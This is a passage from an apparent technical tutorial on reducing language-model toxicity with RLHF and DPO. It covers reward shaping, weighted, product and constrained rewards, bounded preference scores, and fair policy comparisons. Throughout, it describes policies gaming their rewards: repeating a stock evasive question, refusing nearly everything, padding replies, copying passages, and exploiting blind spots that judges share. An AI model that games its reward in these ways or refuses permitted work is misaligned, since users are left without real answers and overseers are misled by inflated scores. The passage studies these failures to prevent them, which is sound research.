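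The two studies disagree about where the reduction happens, but both imply that DPO hides toxicity. Deleting a limited set of vectors might remove it if Lee and colleagues are right, but no such set exists according to Yang and colleagues. They describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and warn that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose them.

A direct test supports the second account. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 most toxic vectors. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. One reason is that a neuron's activation can change sign. A neuron that normally pushes away from toxic words then pushes towards them, so the remaining neurons can still produce toxic text.

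Duan and colleagues then removed a set of toxic directions from every layer's weights. This lowered Qwen3-14B's toxicity score from 0.469 to 0.214, compared with 0.292 for DPO on 2,000 pairs. At 0.214, the model still produces some toxic text unless the classifier is mistaken, although they present the method as eliminating the toxic region. They ranked the directions with a list of bad words, so the method probably targets swearing more than veiled contempt.

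The formula for the best policy implies that toxicity will persist, because it multiplies each reply's original probability by a positive factor, so no reply that the reference model could give ends up with zero probability. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both suspect that the KL penalty is why the changes inside the network are so small and widespread. This hidden toxicity isn't reward hacking, since users do see fewer insults, as the designers intended. But a low toxicity score measures how often a policy produces toxic text under the test conditions, and someone who modifies the weights can change that rate.

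### Fresh comparisons

Continuing to collect comparisons is one way to keep a preference model reliable as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues updated the preference model and the policy about once a week with new human feedback. If the policy has learned to produce a type of reply that the preference model overrates, such replies appear often in the new comparisons, where raters can reject them.

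It can take few labels to detect that raters prefer answers to refusals. If they prefer an answer 60% of the time, about 100 comparisons are enough to put the result two standard errors above even odds. But the trainer has to show raters an answer paired with a refusal. When a policy refuses nearly every time, two samples for the same prompt will usually both be refusals, and the preference model learns nothing about answering from comparing them. The trainer can avoid this by adding an answer from the reference model or an earlier policy.

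Fresh comparisons correct the preference model's mistakes about what raters want, but they don't change what raters want. If crowdworkers prefer evasive replies, a preference model trained on new comparisons from the same crowdworkers will reward evasiveness more reliably. Anthropic's instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies addresses that problem, but it was given to the people evaluating the models. The people who label the training data would need it too. Kim and Lee built their DPO pairs from the model's own replies, and evasiveness still rose by 21 percentage points. They sampled those replies only once, before DPO began, so their result doesn't show what repeated rounds would have achieved.

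Rewards from different weeks aren't directly comparable, because each new preference model can have a different zero point and scale. Bai and colleagues found that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. But this reward is the preference model's own score, so measuring progress from one round to the next still requires a held-out judge.

### Ensembles of preference models

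An ensemble is a group of preference models that differ in their random starting points or in the comparisons they learned from. The trainer can average their scores, take the lowest one, or use the formula described earlier that lowers the reward when the scores differ. Suppose three models give a strange reply scores of 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2, and all three give a good answer 0.9. The strange reply ranks above the good answer if the trainer uses the average, which is 1.2, but below it if the trainer uses the lowest score, which is 0.2. Taking the lowest score protects against a mistake that only one model makes, but it sometimes underrates a good reply that one model scores too low. An ensemble also slows PPO, because every reply has to pass through all the models.

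Suppose the three models score a polite refusal 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, because the raters behind all of them preferred refusals. Even the lowest of these scores is higher than the good answer's. Ensembles are therefore better suited to chance errors on unusual text than to evasiveness or over-refusal, which all the models learned to favor from the same labels. Training each model on comparisons from a different group of raters, or on comparisons made under different instructions about refusing, would make the models more likely to disagree on those replies.

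## Combining a classifier and a preference model in one reward

A toxicity classifier and a preference model make different mistakes, so a reward that uses both can be harder to exploit than either alone. In the four-reply example, averaging the two scores removed the stock phrase's advantage over the civil answer. How well this works in practice depends on how the trainer combines and weights the scores.

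Researchers use "reward shaping" both for extra feedback that speeds up learning without changing the best policy and for changes to the reward that alter which policy is best. Adding a toxicity term to a preference score is meant to change the best policy, and it nearly always does.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task is hard to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. These can encourage the wrong behaviour. In his slides, Klassen (2016) describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for moving towards the goal and had no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

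Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might describe how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and a potential that rises towards the goal, moving away costs the cyclist exactly as much as moving back earns, so riding in a circle gains nothing. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is always zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. Every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

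Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy in their setting, but it can when there is a KL penalty, because it has the same effect as dividing β by that number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

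The choice of potential still affects how quickly the agent learns. Course slides from Brown University (2024) use the example of balancing a pole on a cart. If the only penalty is for dropping the pole, the agent needs many attempts to discover that leaning is dangerous, but with a potential based on the pole's angle, it learns this almost at once. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, this shaping produces the same updates as using the potentials for the agent's initial estimates of future reward, which further training can correct.

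### Rewarding each sentence

Potential-based shaping can also speed up detoxification. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with up to 48 tokens. In one version, the policy received a single reward at the end of each reply, 1 − P(y), where P is Perspective's toxicity score. In the other, it received a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity of the text so far:

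r(j) = P(first j − 1 sentences) − P(first j sentences)

For example, take a reply whose toxicity score is 0 before it begins, 0.05 after one sentence, 0.60 after two and 0.45 after three. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.15, which add up to −0.45. The single reward for the whole reply would have been 0.55, exactly 1 more. This is no coincidence, because every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

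Σ r(j) = P(empty text) − P(y) = [1 − P(y)] + [P(empty text) − 1]

The last bracket is the same for every reply, so it has no effect on π⋆. The KL penalty is also the same in both versions, so they have the same best policy. In the terms of the 1999 theorem, the sentence rewards are the whole-reply reward plus potential-based shaping, where the potential is 1 − P for the text so far and zero once the reply has ended.

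The sum is exact only if later rewards count in full. If each sentence's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, a reply that raises its toxicity by 0.30 in the first sentence loses 0.30 in reward, but one that does so in the third loses only 0.243. The policy could increase its reward by putting insults at the end. Including the discount factor γ in the sentence reward, as the potential-based formula does, prevents this.

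Sentence-level rewards help because they show which sentence was toxic. If the second of three sentences is an insult, a single reward at the end also penalizes the harmless first sentence, and PPO needs many samples to learn which sentence caused the penalty.

The table shows results on the test prompts, averaged over three training runs per policy. Toxicity is the expected maximum over four samples per prompt, and perplexity is measured with GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Like GeDi, DExperts steers the model as it generates text.

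| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, one reward per reply | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The variety of word sequences hardly changed. During training, toxicity fell much faster with sentence rewards, while perplexity stayed low. But sentence rewards require one call to Perspective per sentence instead of one per reply.

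Both rewards have the same best policy when later rewards count in full. The gap between 0.130 and 0.081 is therefore more likely to have arisen because the policy trained with a single reward was further from the optimum when training stopped than because sentence rewards define a better objective.

The optimum also keeps all of Perspective's flaws. If Perspective overestimates the toxicity of harmless text that contains the word "gay", the policy now loses reward at the sentence where the word appears, and may learn to avoid the word sooner. The detoxification results wouldn't show this, because they come from automatic metrics and the toxicity scores apparently come from the same classifier that supplied the reward.

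A small change to the sentence reward would alter the best policy. If the reward for each sentence were 1 minus its toxicity, a polite sentence with a toxicity of 0.02 would add 0.98 to the total, and ten of them would add 9.8. The policy could then raise its reward by padding its replies with pleasantries.

### Weighted sums

The most common way to combine separate scores is to add them. With h for the preference score and t for toxicity, the reward is

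r = h − w t

The weight w sets how much the preference score must rise to offset an increase in toxicity. At w = 1, a 0.1 increase in preference score offsets a 0.1 increase in toxicity, however toxic the reply already is.

The next table applies several combinations to three invented replies. The preference score here runs from 0 to 1. The product is h × (1 − t), and the threshold version penalises only toxicity above 0.2, with a weight of 1.

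| Reply | h | t | Sum, w = 0.2 | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 6 | Product | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Civil answer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Evasive reply | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The civil answer has the highest sum at any weight between 0.33 and 5.56. The blunt answer has the highest sum below that range, and the evasive answer does above it. A trainer who keeps raising the weight to lower the toxicity score will end up with an evasive policy, even though the preference model gives evasive answers low scores.

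Trainers usually choose the weight by training policies at several values and comparing them on a held-out measure. This takes a lot of compute when there are more than two scores. The best weight also depends on how long training lasts, because a combination that works well early on can lead to overoptimisation later.

In an experiment on answering questions from given passages, Wu and colleagues showed how much a small change in one reward weight can matter. They trained three reward models on errors that crowdworkers had marked. One judged whether each part of a sentence was relevant, one whether each sentence was factually correct, and one whether the whole answer was complete. The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores.

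| Weight on relevance | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged correct | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 110 |

The other two weights stayed at 0.5 for correctness and 0.3 for completeness. Relevance and completeness conflicted because background information makes an answer more complete but often counts as irrelevant. Without the relevance model, answers grew to an average length of 179 and were mostly text copied from the passages.

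The form of the reward probably contributed to the copying. The correctness model gives +1 for a sentence without an error and −1 for a sentence with one, which isn't potential-based shaping. In the run without the relevance model, 77% of sentences passed, so each extra sentence added 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 on average before weighting, and longer answers received more reward.

Separate scores also have an advantage over a single preference model. The completeness model picked the better answer in 71% of comparisons, while a model trained on overall preferences did so in 57%. Narrow questions seem easier to learn, and crowdworkers also agreed on them more often. In a human evaluation of 200 questions, the policy trained on the three rewards gave more complete answers than the one trained on overall preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete ones in 9.5%. Its answers were better overall in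 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference of 12 answers that could be due to chance. The experiment shows how weights work, but not which ones to use for detoxification, because none of the scores measured toxicity.

### Scores on different scales

The weights in a combined reward indicate little about each score's influence unless the scores have similar spreads. Suppose a trainer gives a weight of 0.5 to both a preference score and one minus the toxicity score. Across the model's replies, the preference score has a standard deviation of 2 and the toxicity score has one of 0.1. A reply one standard deviation better in preference gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 in reward, while a reply one standard deviation less toxic gains 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The preference score therefore has 20 times the influence. To balance the two, the toxicity weight would have to be 20 times the preference weight.

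The ratio shifts during training. Once the worst replies have disappeared, the toxicity score may have a standard deviation of only 0.01, which makes the ratio 200 to 1. Some trainers correct for this by continually dividing each score by its current standard deviation, but here that would magnify the remaining differences in toxicity tenfold. The gap between scores of 0.01 and 0.02 would count as much as the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 did at the start, even though a gap so close to zero probably reflects classifier error more than rudeness. Measuring each score's standard deviation once, on the reference model's replies, and keeping it fixed avoids this magnification.

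A Bradley–Terry preference model allows a more meaningful choice of the toxicity weight w. If 70% of raters prefer one reply to another, the gap between the two preference scores is 0.85. A trainer who thinks 0.1 of extra toxicity should cancel out a 70% majority should set w = 0.85/0.1 = 8.5. This still relies on both scorers being accurate.

### Products and thresholds

A product makes each score's influence depend on the other:

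r = h × (1 − t)

Lowering toxicity by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward of a reply with a preference score of 0.9, but only 0.03 if the preference score is 0.3. A reply that does badly on either measure therefore gets a low reward, whether it is polite but evasive or useful but very toxic. The formula also contains an implicit weight, because the trainer can raise (1 − t) to a power k. In the three-reply example, the civil answer gets the highest reward for any k between about 0.29 and 10.3, and the evasive reply does above that.

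Multiplication only works if both scores are positive. A raw preference score can be negative, and its zero point is arbitrary. If two replies both have a preference score of −1, and their toxicity scores are 0.02 and 0.90, multiplying preference by one minus toxicity gives −0.98 and −0.10, so the more toxic reply gets the higher reward. Adding 5 to every preference score would reverse this order, but would not affect the order if the reward were a sum.

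A threshold makes toxicity free up to a limit τ:

r = h − w × max(0, t − τ)

The toxicity term then gives the policy no incentive to make a civil answer blander. With τ = 0.2, the evasive reply in the table can't get the higher reward at any weight, because its lower toxicity score no longer gives it an advantage. A threshold also reduces the effect of some classifier errors. If a harmless mention of gay people scores 0.25 instead of 0.05, the error adds a penalty of 0.05w, compared with 0.20w in a plain weighted sum.

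The drawback is that toxicity scoring below the threshold receives no penalty. If raters slightly prefer a sarcastic tone, the policy can become more sarcastic until its score reaches 0.2. Veiled contempt that scores 0.15 also goes unpenalized, and only the preference model can discourage it. To choose the threshold, a trainer can have people label a sample of the policy's replies and find the score above which they usually see toxicity. The trainer needs to repeat this because, as toxic replies become rarer, a reply with a given score is less likely to be toxic.

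Some trainers use a hard cut-off instead, giving every reply that scores above a toxicity threshold the same low reward. Classifier errors near the threshold then matter much more. If the threshold is 0.2, a reply scoring 0.21 may lose its whole reward while one scoring 0.19 loses nothing.

### Constraints

A constraint replaces the weight with a limit. The trainer asks for the highest average preference score, minus the usual KL penalty, among policies whose average toxicity is at most c. To solve this, training works with the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty:

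E[h] − β KL − μ (E[t] − c)

Here E stands for the average over the policy's replies, and μ is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts as it goes. After each batch, it changes by the amount of the violation times a step size η, but never falls below zero:

new μ = max(0, μ + η (average toxicity − c))

If the toxicity limit is 0.05, the batch's average toxicity is 0.12 and the step size is 2, μ rises from 1.00 to 1.14. If average toxicity later falls to 0.03, each batch lowers μ by 0.04, which gives the preference score more influence. The rule for β in Reinforce-Detoxify works much the same way, but uses a target KL divergence instead of a toxicity limit.

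A constraint still involves a trade-off between the two scores. The best policy under the constraint is the same as the best policy for a weighted sum with w equal to the final μ. But a limit is easier to explain than a weight, it doesn't depend on the scale of the preference score, and anyone can check whether a policy meets it.

A limit on average toxicity lets the policy mix good and bad replies. In the three-reply example, without the KL penalty, the best policy under a limit of 0.16 gives the civil answer 80% of the time and the blunt one 20%. Under a limit of 0.05, which sounds only slightly stricter than the civil answer's toxicity of 0.10, most replies are evasive (56%) and the rest are civil (44%).

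Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. An average toxicity score of 0.05 could mean that one reply in 20 scores the maximum of 1 and the rest score 0. Separate limits for different kinds of prompt, or a limit on the share of replies above some threshold, would give more protection.

### Where each score stops helping

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to stop a policy from overoptimising either part of a combined reward. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's line matched the one a person had written. The other, from a RoBERTa classifier, was 1 if both lines had the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

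Their evaluation score was the average of six other automatic metrics, three for word overlap and three for diversity, which they used in place of human judgments. They first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, with five random seeds each. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell. A reward's "proxy point" is their term for the reward value at which the evaluation score peaks.

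Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all ten runs. Its highest point, at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, differed from the proxy points they had found for each reward alone. The two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. A limit found by training on toxicity alone may therefore be wrong for a reward that combines a toxicity classifier with a preference model.

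They then tested several ways of training towards these targets:

- **Fixed weights.** Ordinary PPO maximised a weighted sum with a KL penalty.
- **Reaching the targets.** The policy stayed as close as possible to the reference model while both scores reached at least their proxy points.
- **Matching the targets.** The policy again stayed close to the reference model, but both scores had to equal their proxy points. A multiplier could turn negative, so that training lowered a score that had risen too far.
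- **Staying below the targets.** The policy maximised the weighted sum while neither score exceeded its proxy point.

Matching the targets gave the best evaluation score at the end of training, slightly ahead of reaching them. Both beat ordinary PPO, whose weights the researchers had chosen after ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. Staying below the targets did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The matching method also did better than PPO when training was three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

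Finding the proxy points takes several training runs, so the paper also tests a search that adjusts the targets within a single run. The search reached good results with far less total training, and it still beat PPO when a third reward was added. According to the paper, the range of workable targets was small in these tests, which made the search easier.

All of these methods need regular access to a measure of true quality. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often combined rewards fail, because Moskovitz and colleagues designed the evaluation score to rise and then fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model, with a gold model as the measure of true quality. It repeats the search for the proxy point and uses the most conservative result.

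The idea fits toxicity well. Welbl and colleagues found that most of the high toxicity scores left after strong detoxification were false positives, which suggests aiming for a low score rather than the lowest possible one. The matching method would be a poor choice, however, because if average toxicity fell below its target, the multiplier would change sign and training would reward toxic replies. A one-sided limit avoids this, although a policy that otherwise stays close to a toxic reference model will tend to settle at the limit.

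### Bounded preference scores

Raw preference scores have no upper limit, so in a weighted sum a high enough preference score can offset any amount of toxicity. With a toxicity weight of w = 2, an abusive reply with a preference score of 6 and a toxicity of 0.9 gets a reward of 4.2, while a civil one with scores of 2 and 0.05 gets 1.9. The preference model probably scored the abusive reply too high, but training still rewards the policy for producing it.

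Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a bounded reward called Preference As Reward, or PAR. It compares the policy's reply with a reply from the starting model to the same prompt:

r = σ(h − h_ref)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a rater would prefer the policy's reply. It starts near 0.5 and can't exceed 1. Raising the preference score from 1 to 2 points above the comparison reply's score adds 0.15 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 5 points above adds only 0.01. If the comparison reply in the example above scores 1, the abusive reply's reward is now 0.99 − 1.8 = −0.81 and the civil one's is 0.73 − 0.1 = 0.63. At w = 2, no preference score can offset more than 0.5 of extra toxicity.

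PAR changes the differences in reward between replies, and therefore the best policy under a KL penalty. This means it isn't potential-based shaping, despite the paper's title. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes bounding the reward as one way to limit how much optimisation amplifies a scorer's errors.

Fu and colleagues tested PAR with a single preference model and no toxicity classifier. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 with PPO and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the trained model's replies with the starting model's. The table shows the trained model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for length. The best checkpoint is the saved copy with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

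| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the data | Win rate at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw preference score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Merged model from five preference models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The policy trained on the raw score collapsed, although it had been as good as any of the others earlier in training. The policy trained with PAR kept a high win rate throughout, even after two passes through the data, when the other two alternatives in the table had begun to fail. PAR therefore gives the trainer more time to stop, but the policy is no better at its peak, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. PAR needed only one comparison reply per prompt.

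PPO, rather than flaws in the preference model, may have caused part of the collapse. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. Fu and colleagues also tried GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares several replies to the same prompt. They saw no reward hacking with GRPO in their setting, even with unbounded rewards.

Bounding the preference score also makes it easier to combine with a toxicity score, because both then run from 0 to 1 and estimate a share of raters. Bounding doesn't correct the preference model's ranking, so if raters prefer a refusal to an answer, the refusal still scores higher.

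### Several toxicity detectors in one reward

Some combined rewards contain only toxicity scores, on the theory that several detectors will catch more toxicity than one. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024) used three detectors to train BlenderBot 1, a chatbot with 90 million parameters. They used Perspective to detect open abuse and Microsoft's ToxiGen HateBERT to detect veiled hostility. They trained the third, ToxDialogDefender, to judge a reply in the context of the conversation, because "yes, I agree" is harmless by itself but not after a racist remark.

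Each detector did better on a different kind of text. On comments from Jigsaw's data, Perspective was right 91% of the time and HateBERT 82%. On ToxiGen's examples of veiled hostility, Perspective was right only 62% of the time and HateBERT 87%. The team combined them with a logistic regression, a weighted sum whose weights come from labelled examples instead of trial and error. The combination was right 86% of the time on a third dataset that it hadn't been trained on, compared with 82% for Perspective and 80% for HateBERT.

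The reward was −1 if the combined detector classified a reply as toxic. Otherwise, ToxDialogDefender classified the reply, and the reward was −1 for toxic and +1 for harmless. The prompts were posts from 4chan's political board, including many that had provoked toxic replies from the chatbot.

PPO training reduced the share of toxic replies on the test prompts from 23.9% to 4.9% in the best of three runs. But after 10 to 20 of the 100 training rounds, the chatbot's replies began to depend less on the prompt. It began to repeat a stock reply, saying that it wasn't sure what the user was talking about and asking what they meant. All three detectors give this reply the full +1 after almost any post.

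The problem didn't show up in the automatic quality scores, because a grammatical question about what the user means fits nearly any conversation. The median coherence score rose from 0.988 to 0.991, and a score for grammar, repetition and focus rose from 0.82 to 0.84. The paper doesn't mention any toxicity measure other than the detectors used for the reward, or report how many harmless replies were real answers. Adding toxicity detectors can close gaps in what counts as toxic, but these detectors don't reward a reply for answering the user.

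### Scoring replies against written rules

The right reply depends on the request, but neither a toxicity score nor a fixed weight takes the request into account. A refusal is appropriate for someone planning a burglary but not for a driver who has locked the keys in the car. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) deals with this by distinguishing three kinds of desired reply: a hard refusal, a soft refusal and compliance. It gives a user asking how to kill themselves as one example of a request that calls for a soft refusal.

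The method breaks down the quality of a reply into simple true-or-false statements. Some concern toxicity, such as whether the reply contains insults or threats. Others concern how the reply refuses, such as whether it judges the user, cites a safety policy or adds anything beyond a brief refusal. The kind of reply determines how serious each fault is. In a refusal, insults and threats are "unacceptable", while citing the safety policy is "undesired".

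Such a list makes the trade-offs in a combined reward easier to see. A single preference score may favor preachy refusals without making this visible, but with the list, the trainer can measure preachiness separately and adjust its weight. A trainer could also treat the two levels of fault differently, for example with a hard cut-off for unacceptable faults and a small weight for undesired ones.

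Each judgment is still a proxy, and a mistake about which kind of reply a request calls for could affect every later step. If the system misclassifies the driver's question as calling for a hard refusal, a brief, polite refusal satisfies the rules and any useful advice counts as unwanted extra content.

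## Setting up a fair comparison of the three policies

A policy will usually do best on the measure it was trained against, whether that is a toxicity classifier or a preference model. To find out which reward produced the better model, a trainer has to score all three policies on the same measures, including some not used in training. The policies also have to be alike in everything except the reward, especially in how far they have moved from the reference model.

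### Every policy on every measure

In the four-reply example, how the policies compare depends heavily on the choice of measure. The table gives the three policies' average scores at β = 0.02 and the share of their replies that are the civil answer, the best of the four.

| Policy | Classifier score | Preference score | True quality | Civil answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 50% |
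| Classifier | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 9% |
| Preference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 3% |
| Combined | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 16% |

All three policies are worse than the reference model, and the classifier policy is the worst, yet all three have far better classifier scores than the reference model. The classifier policy has the best score only because 83% of its replies are the stock phrase.

The classifier policy's preference score is 0.40, well below the reference model's 0.61, which reveals the problem with that policy. But the preference policy gets the highest preference score, even though 97% of its replies are refusals. The classifier score misses this problem because refusals also score highly on it. Scoring each policy with the other policy's reward therefore catches only the errors that the two scorers don't share. True-quality scores aren't available in real training, so held-out judges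 and human raters have to take their place.

### Why the KL divergence must match

At β = 0.02, the classifier, preference and combined policies have moved 2.14, 2.11 and 1.60 nats from the reference model. The same β pushes the combined policy less hard towards the refusal than the preference policy, because the combined reward scores the refusal only 0.065 above the civil answer, while the preference reward scores it 0.10 above. The combined reward's apparent advantage over the preference reward in the table, 0.48 to 0.42, may therefore reflect this weaker push rather than a better reward.

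At β = 0.013, the combined policy's gap divided by β is 0.065/0.013 = 5, the same as the preference policy's 0.10/0.02. The combined policy then also moves 2.11 nats, its true quality falls to 0.42, and its replies are almost identical to the preference policy's. The next table gives true quality when β is set separately for each reward so that all three policies move equally far.

| KL in nats | Classifier | Preference | Combined |
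|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2.11 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

At an equal β of 0.1, the combined reward appeared to beat the preference reward by 0.04. At equal KL, its lead is at most 0.01 and soon disappears, but it does beat the classifier reward at all three KL distances.

Research on training algorithms already follows the same principle. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) argues that a slightly higher reward isn't necessarily an improvement if it comes with a much higher KL divergence. Its experiment on the sentiment of generated text used 22 runs, with several settings for how far each algorithm could move the policy from the reference model. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the average true reward and the KL divergence on test prompts, which gave a curve of reward against KL divergence for each algorithm. A comparison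 of toxicity rewards can use the same plot, with a held-out measure of quality in place of the true reward.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL during training and shows a hook shape for ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy moves too far and then comes part of the way back. Such a run reaches the same KL twice, possibly with different replies each time. A rule chosen in advance, such as taking the first checkpoint to reach the target KL, stops the trainer from picking whichever checkpoint looks better.

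For a real model, the trainer has to estimate the KL divergence from a sample of replies to held-out prompts. If the log-probability ratios of whole replies have a standard deviation of 5 nats, averaging over 1,000 replies gives a standard error of about 0.16 nats. Each ratio is a sum over all the tokens in a reply, so a policy that learns to write longer replies will have a higher KL even if its drift per token stays the same. Reporting the average reply length next to the KL lets readers check for this.

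It is better to compare the policies at several distances, and then to compare each policy's best checkpoint, because a comparison at a single distance would be unfair to a reward that stays reliable further out. The trainer should choose each checkpoint on one set of prompts and test it on another, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

### The procedure

A fair comparison could run as follows.

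1. Start all three policies from the same model and keep a frozen copy as the reference model.
2. Build the combined reward from the same classifier and the same preference model that the other two policies train on.
3. Use the same training prompts, optimiser, batch size and length limit, and allow each reward the same number of trial runs for choosing settings.
4. Train each policy with the same set of random seeds, at least five if the budget allows.
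5. Save checkpoints regularly and select those nearest to KL targets fixed in advance, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats.
6. Have every selected checkpoint and the reference model answer the same test prompts, some provocative and some harmless.
7. Score all the replies with the classifier, the preference model and at least two held-out judges.
8. Ask people who don't know which policy wrote a reply to rate its toxicity and its usefulness.
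9. Record length, diversity, the rate of evasive replies and the loss on each dialect.

Keeping the optimiser fixed matters because the choice of optimiser can have a larger effect than the choice of reward. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on one safety reward with two algorithms. GRPO reduced the average harmfulness rating from 0.19 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, while PPO reduced it only to 0.16, a change that could be due to chance. Someone who used GRPO with one reward and PPO with another might credit such a difference to the reward. The best-of-n results of Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that matching KL doesn't solve this problem.

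DPO makes it easy to change only the reward. The starting model writes several candidate replies to each prompt, and all three scorers rank the same candidates. Each scorer's highest-ranked reply becomes the chosen one and its lowest-ranked the rejected one, so the three training sets differ only in their labels. Unlike PPO, this design can't show whether one reward is easier to exploit through new kinds of reply.

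Several seeds are necessary because two runs with the same reward can end differently. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained Llama-3.1-8B against safety judges that return the probability that a reply is harmful. With the open classifier WildGuard as the judge, one of the two seeds showed a significant rise, according to one of the two reference judges, in harmful replies that WildGuard confidently passed as safe. A single run could have supported either conclusion about whether training against WildGuard increases such replies.

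*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares two sources of labels for DPO. It trains Gemma-4-12B on each source with the same five seeds, compares runs that share a seed, and reports each seed's result in its main evaluation. Pairing the runs helps if the seed determines the order of the training examples, because variation in that order then affects both policies alike.

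### Judges that don't share the reward's errors

A judge not used in training may still make the same mistakes as the reward. In offline tests on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, Lee and colleagues found 30 that Jev, a commercial safety judge, confidently rated safe. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, compared with about 3 if the two judges' errors had been independent. If a policy learned to produce replies like those 15, they would be rated safe by both judges.

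Researchers often choose a larger model as the judge. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) trains its policies on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model and evaluates them with a separately trained 7-billion-parameter one. This guards against some of the smaller model's errors, but two models of the same family may well share others. With enough preference data, a trainer can also split the comparisons in half and train a preference model on each half, one for the reward and the other for the test. Like an ensemble, this method catches chance errors but not a shared preference for refusals.

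Using several judges of different origin gives a better idea of how much a result depends on the judge. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to be less toxic, using a hate-speech classifier as the reward. The final checkpoints from all runs, with five seeds each, continued the same 500 prompts, and four classifiers, including the one used as the reward, scored the continuations. With one training target, the paper's methods of selecting training data beat standard PPO under all four classifiers, but the size of the advantage varied. For one of the methods, toxicity was lower than PPO's by a factor of four under the paper's main judge and by a factor of about ten under two English classifiers. Those two classifiers were both trained on Jigsaw's comments, so they aren't independent of each other.

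An open-weight classifier is also a useful check on a service that changes over time, such as Perspective. Troshin and colleagues repeated their Perspective evaluation with one for this reason and found the same relative results.

General language models can judge both usefulness and toxicity, but they sometimes disagree. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) had a Claude model and a GPT model rate the helpfulness of replies from a small policy at successive checkpoints. When the policy was trained with PPO and no KL penalty, the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 9.4% of the comparisons. Averaging the scores would have hidden this, so it is better to report each judge's results separately. A judge that compares two replies side by side should see them in both orders, as in the Jev study, because language models can favour a reply because of its position.

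### Blind human ratings

Human ratings are expensive, but automatic judges can't fully replace them. Two annotators in the Jev study labelled 200 replies from the end of training and found ten harmful ones that the training judge had rated safe with high confidence. None of the language models that Lee and colleagues tried as judges, including frontier models, detected more than one of the ten.

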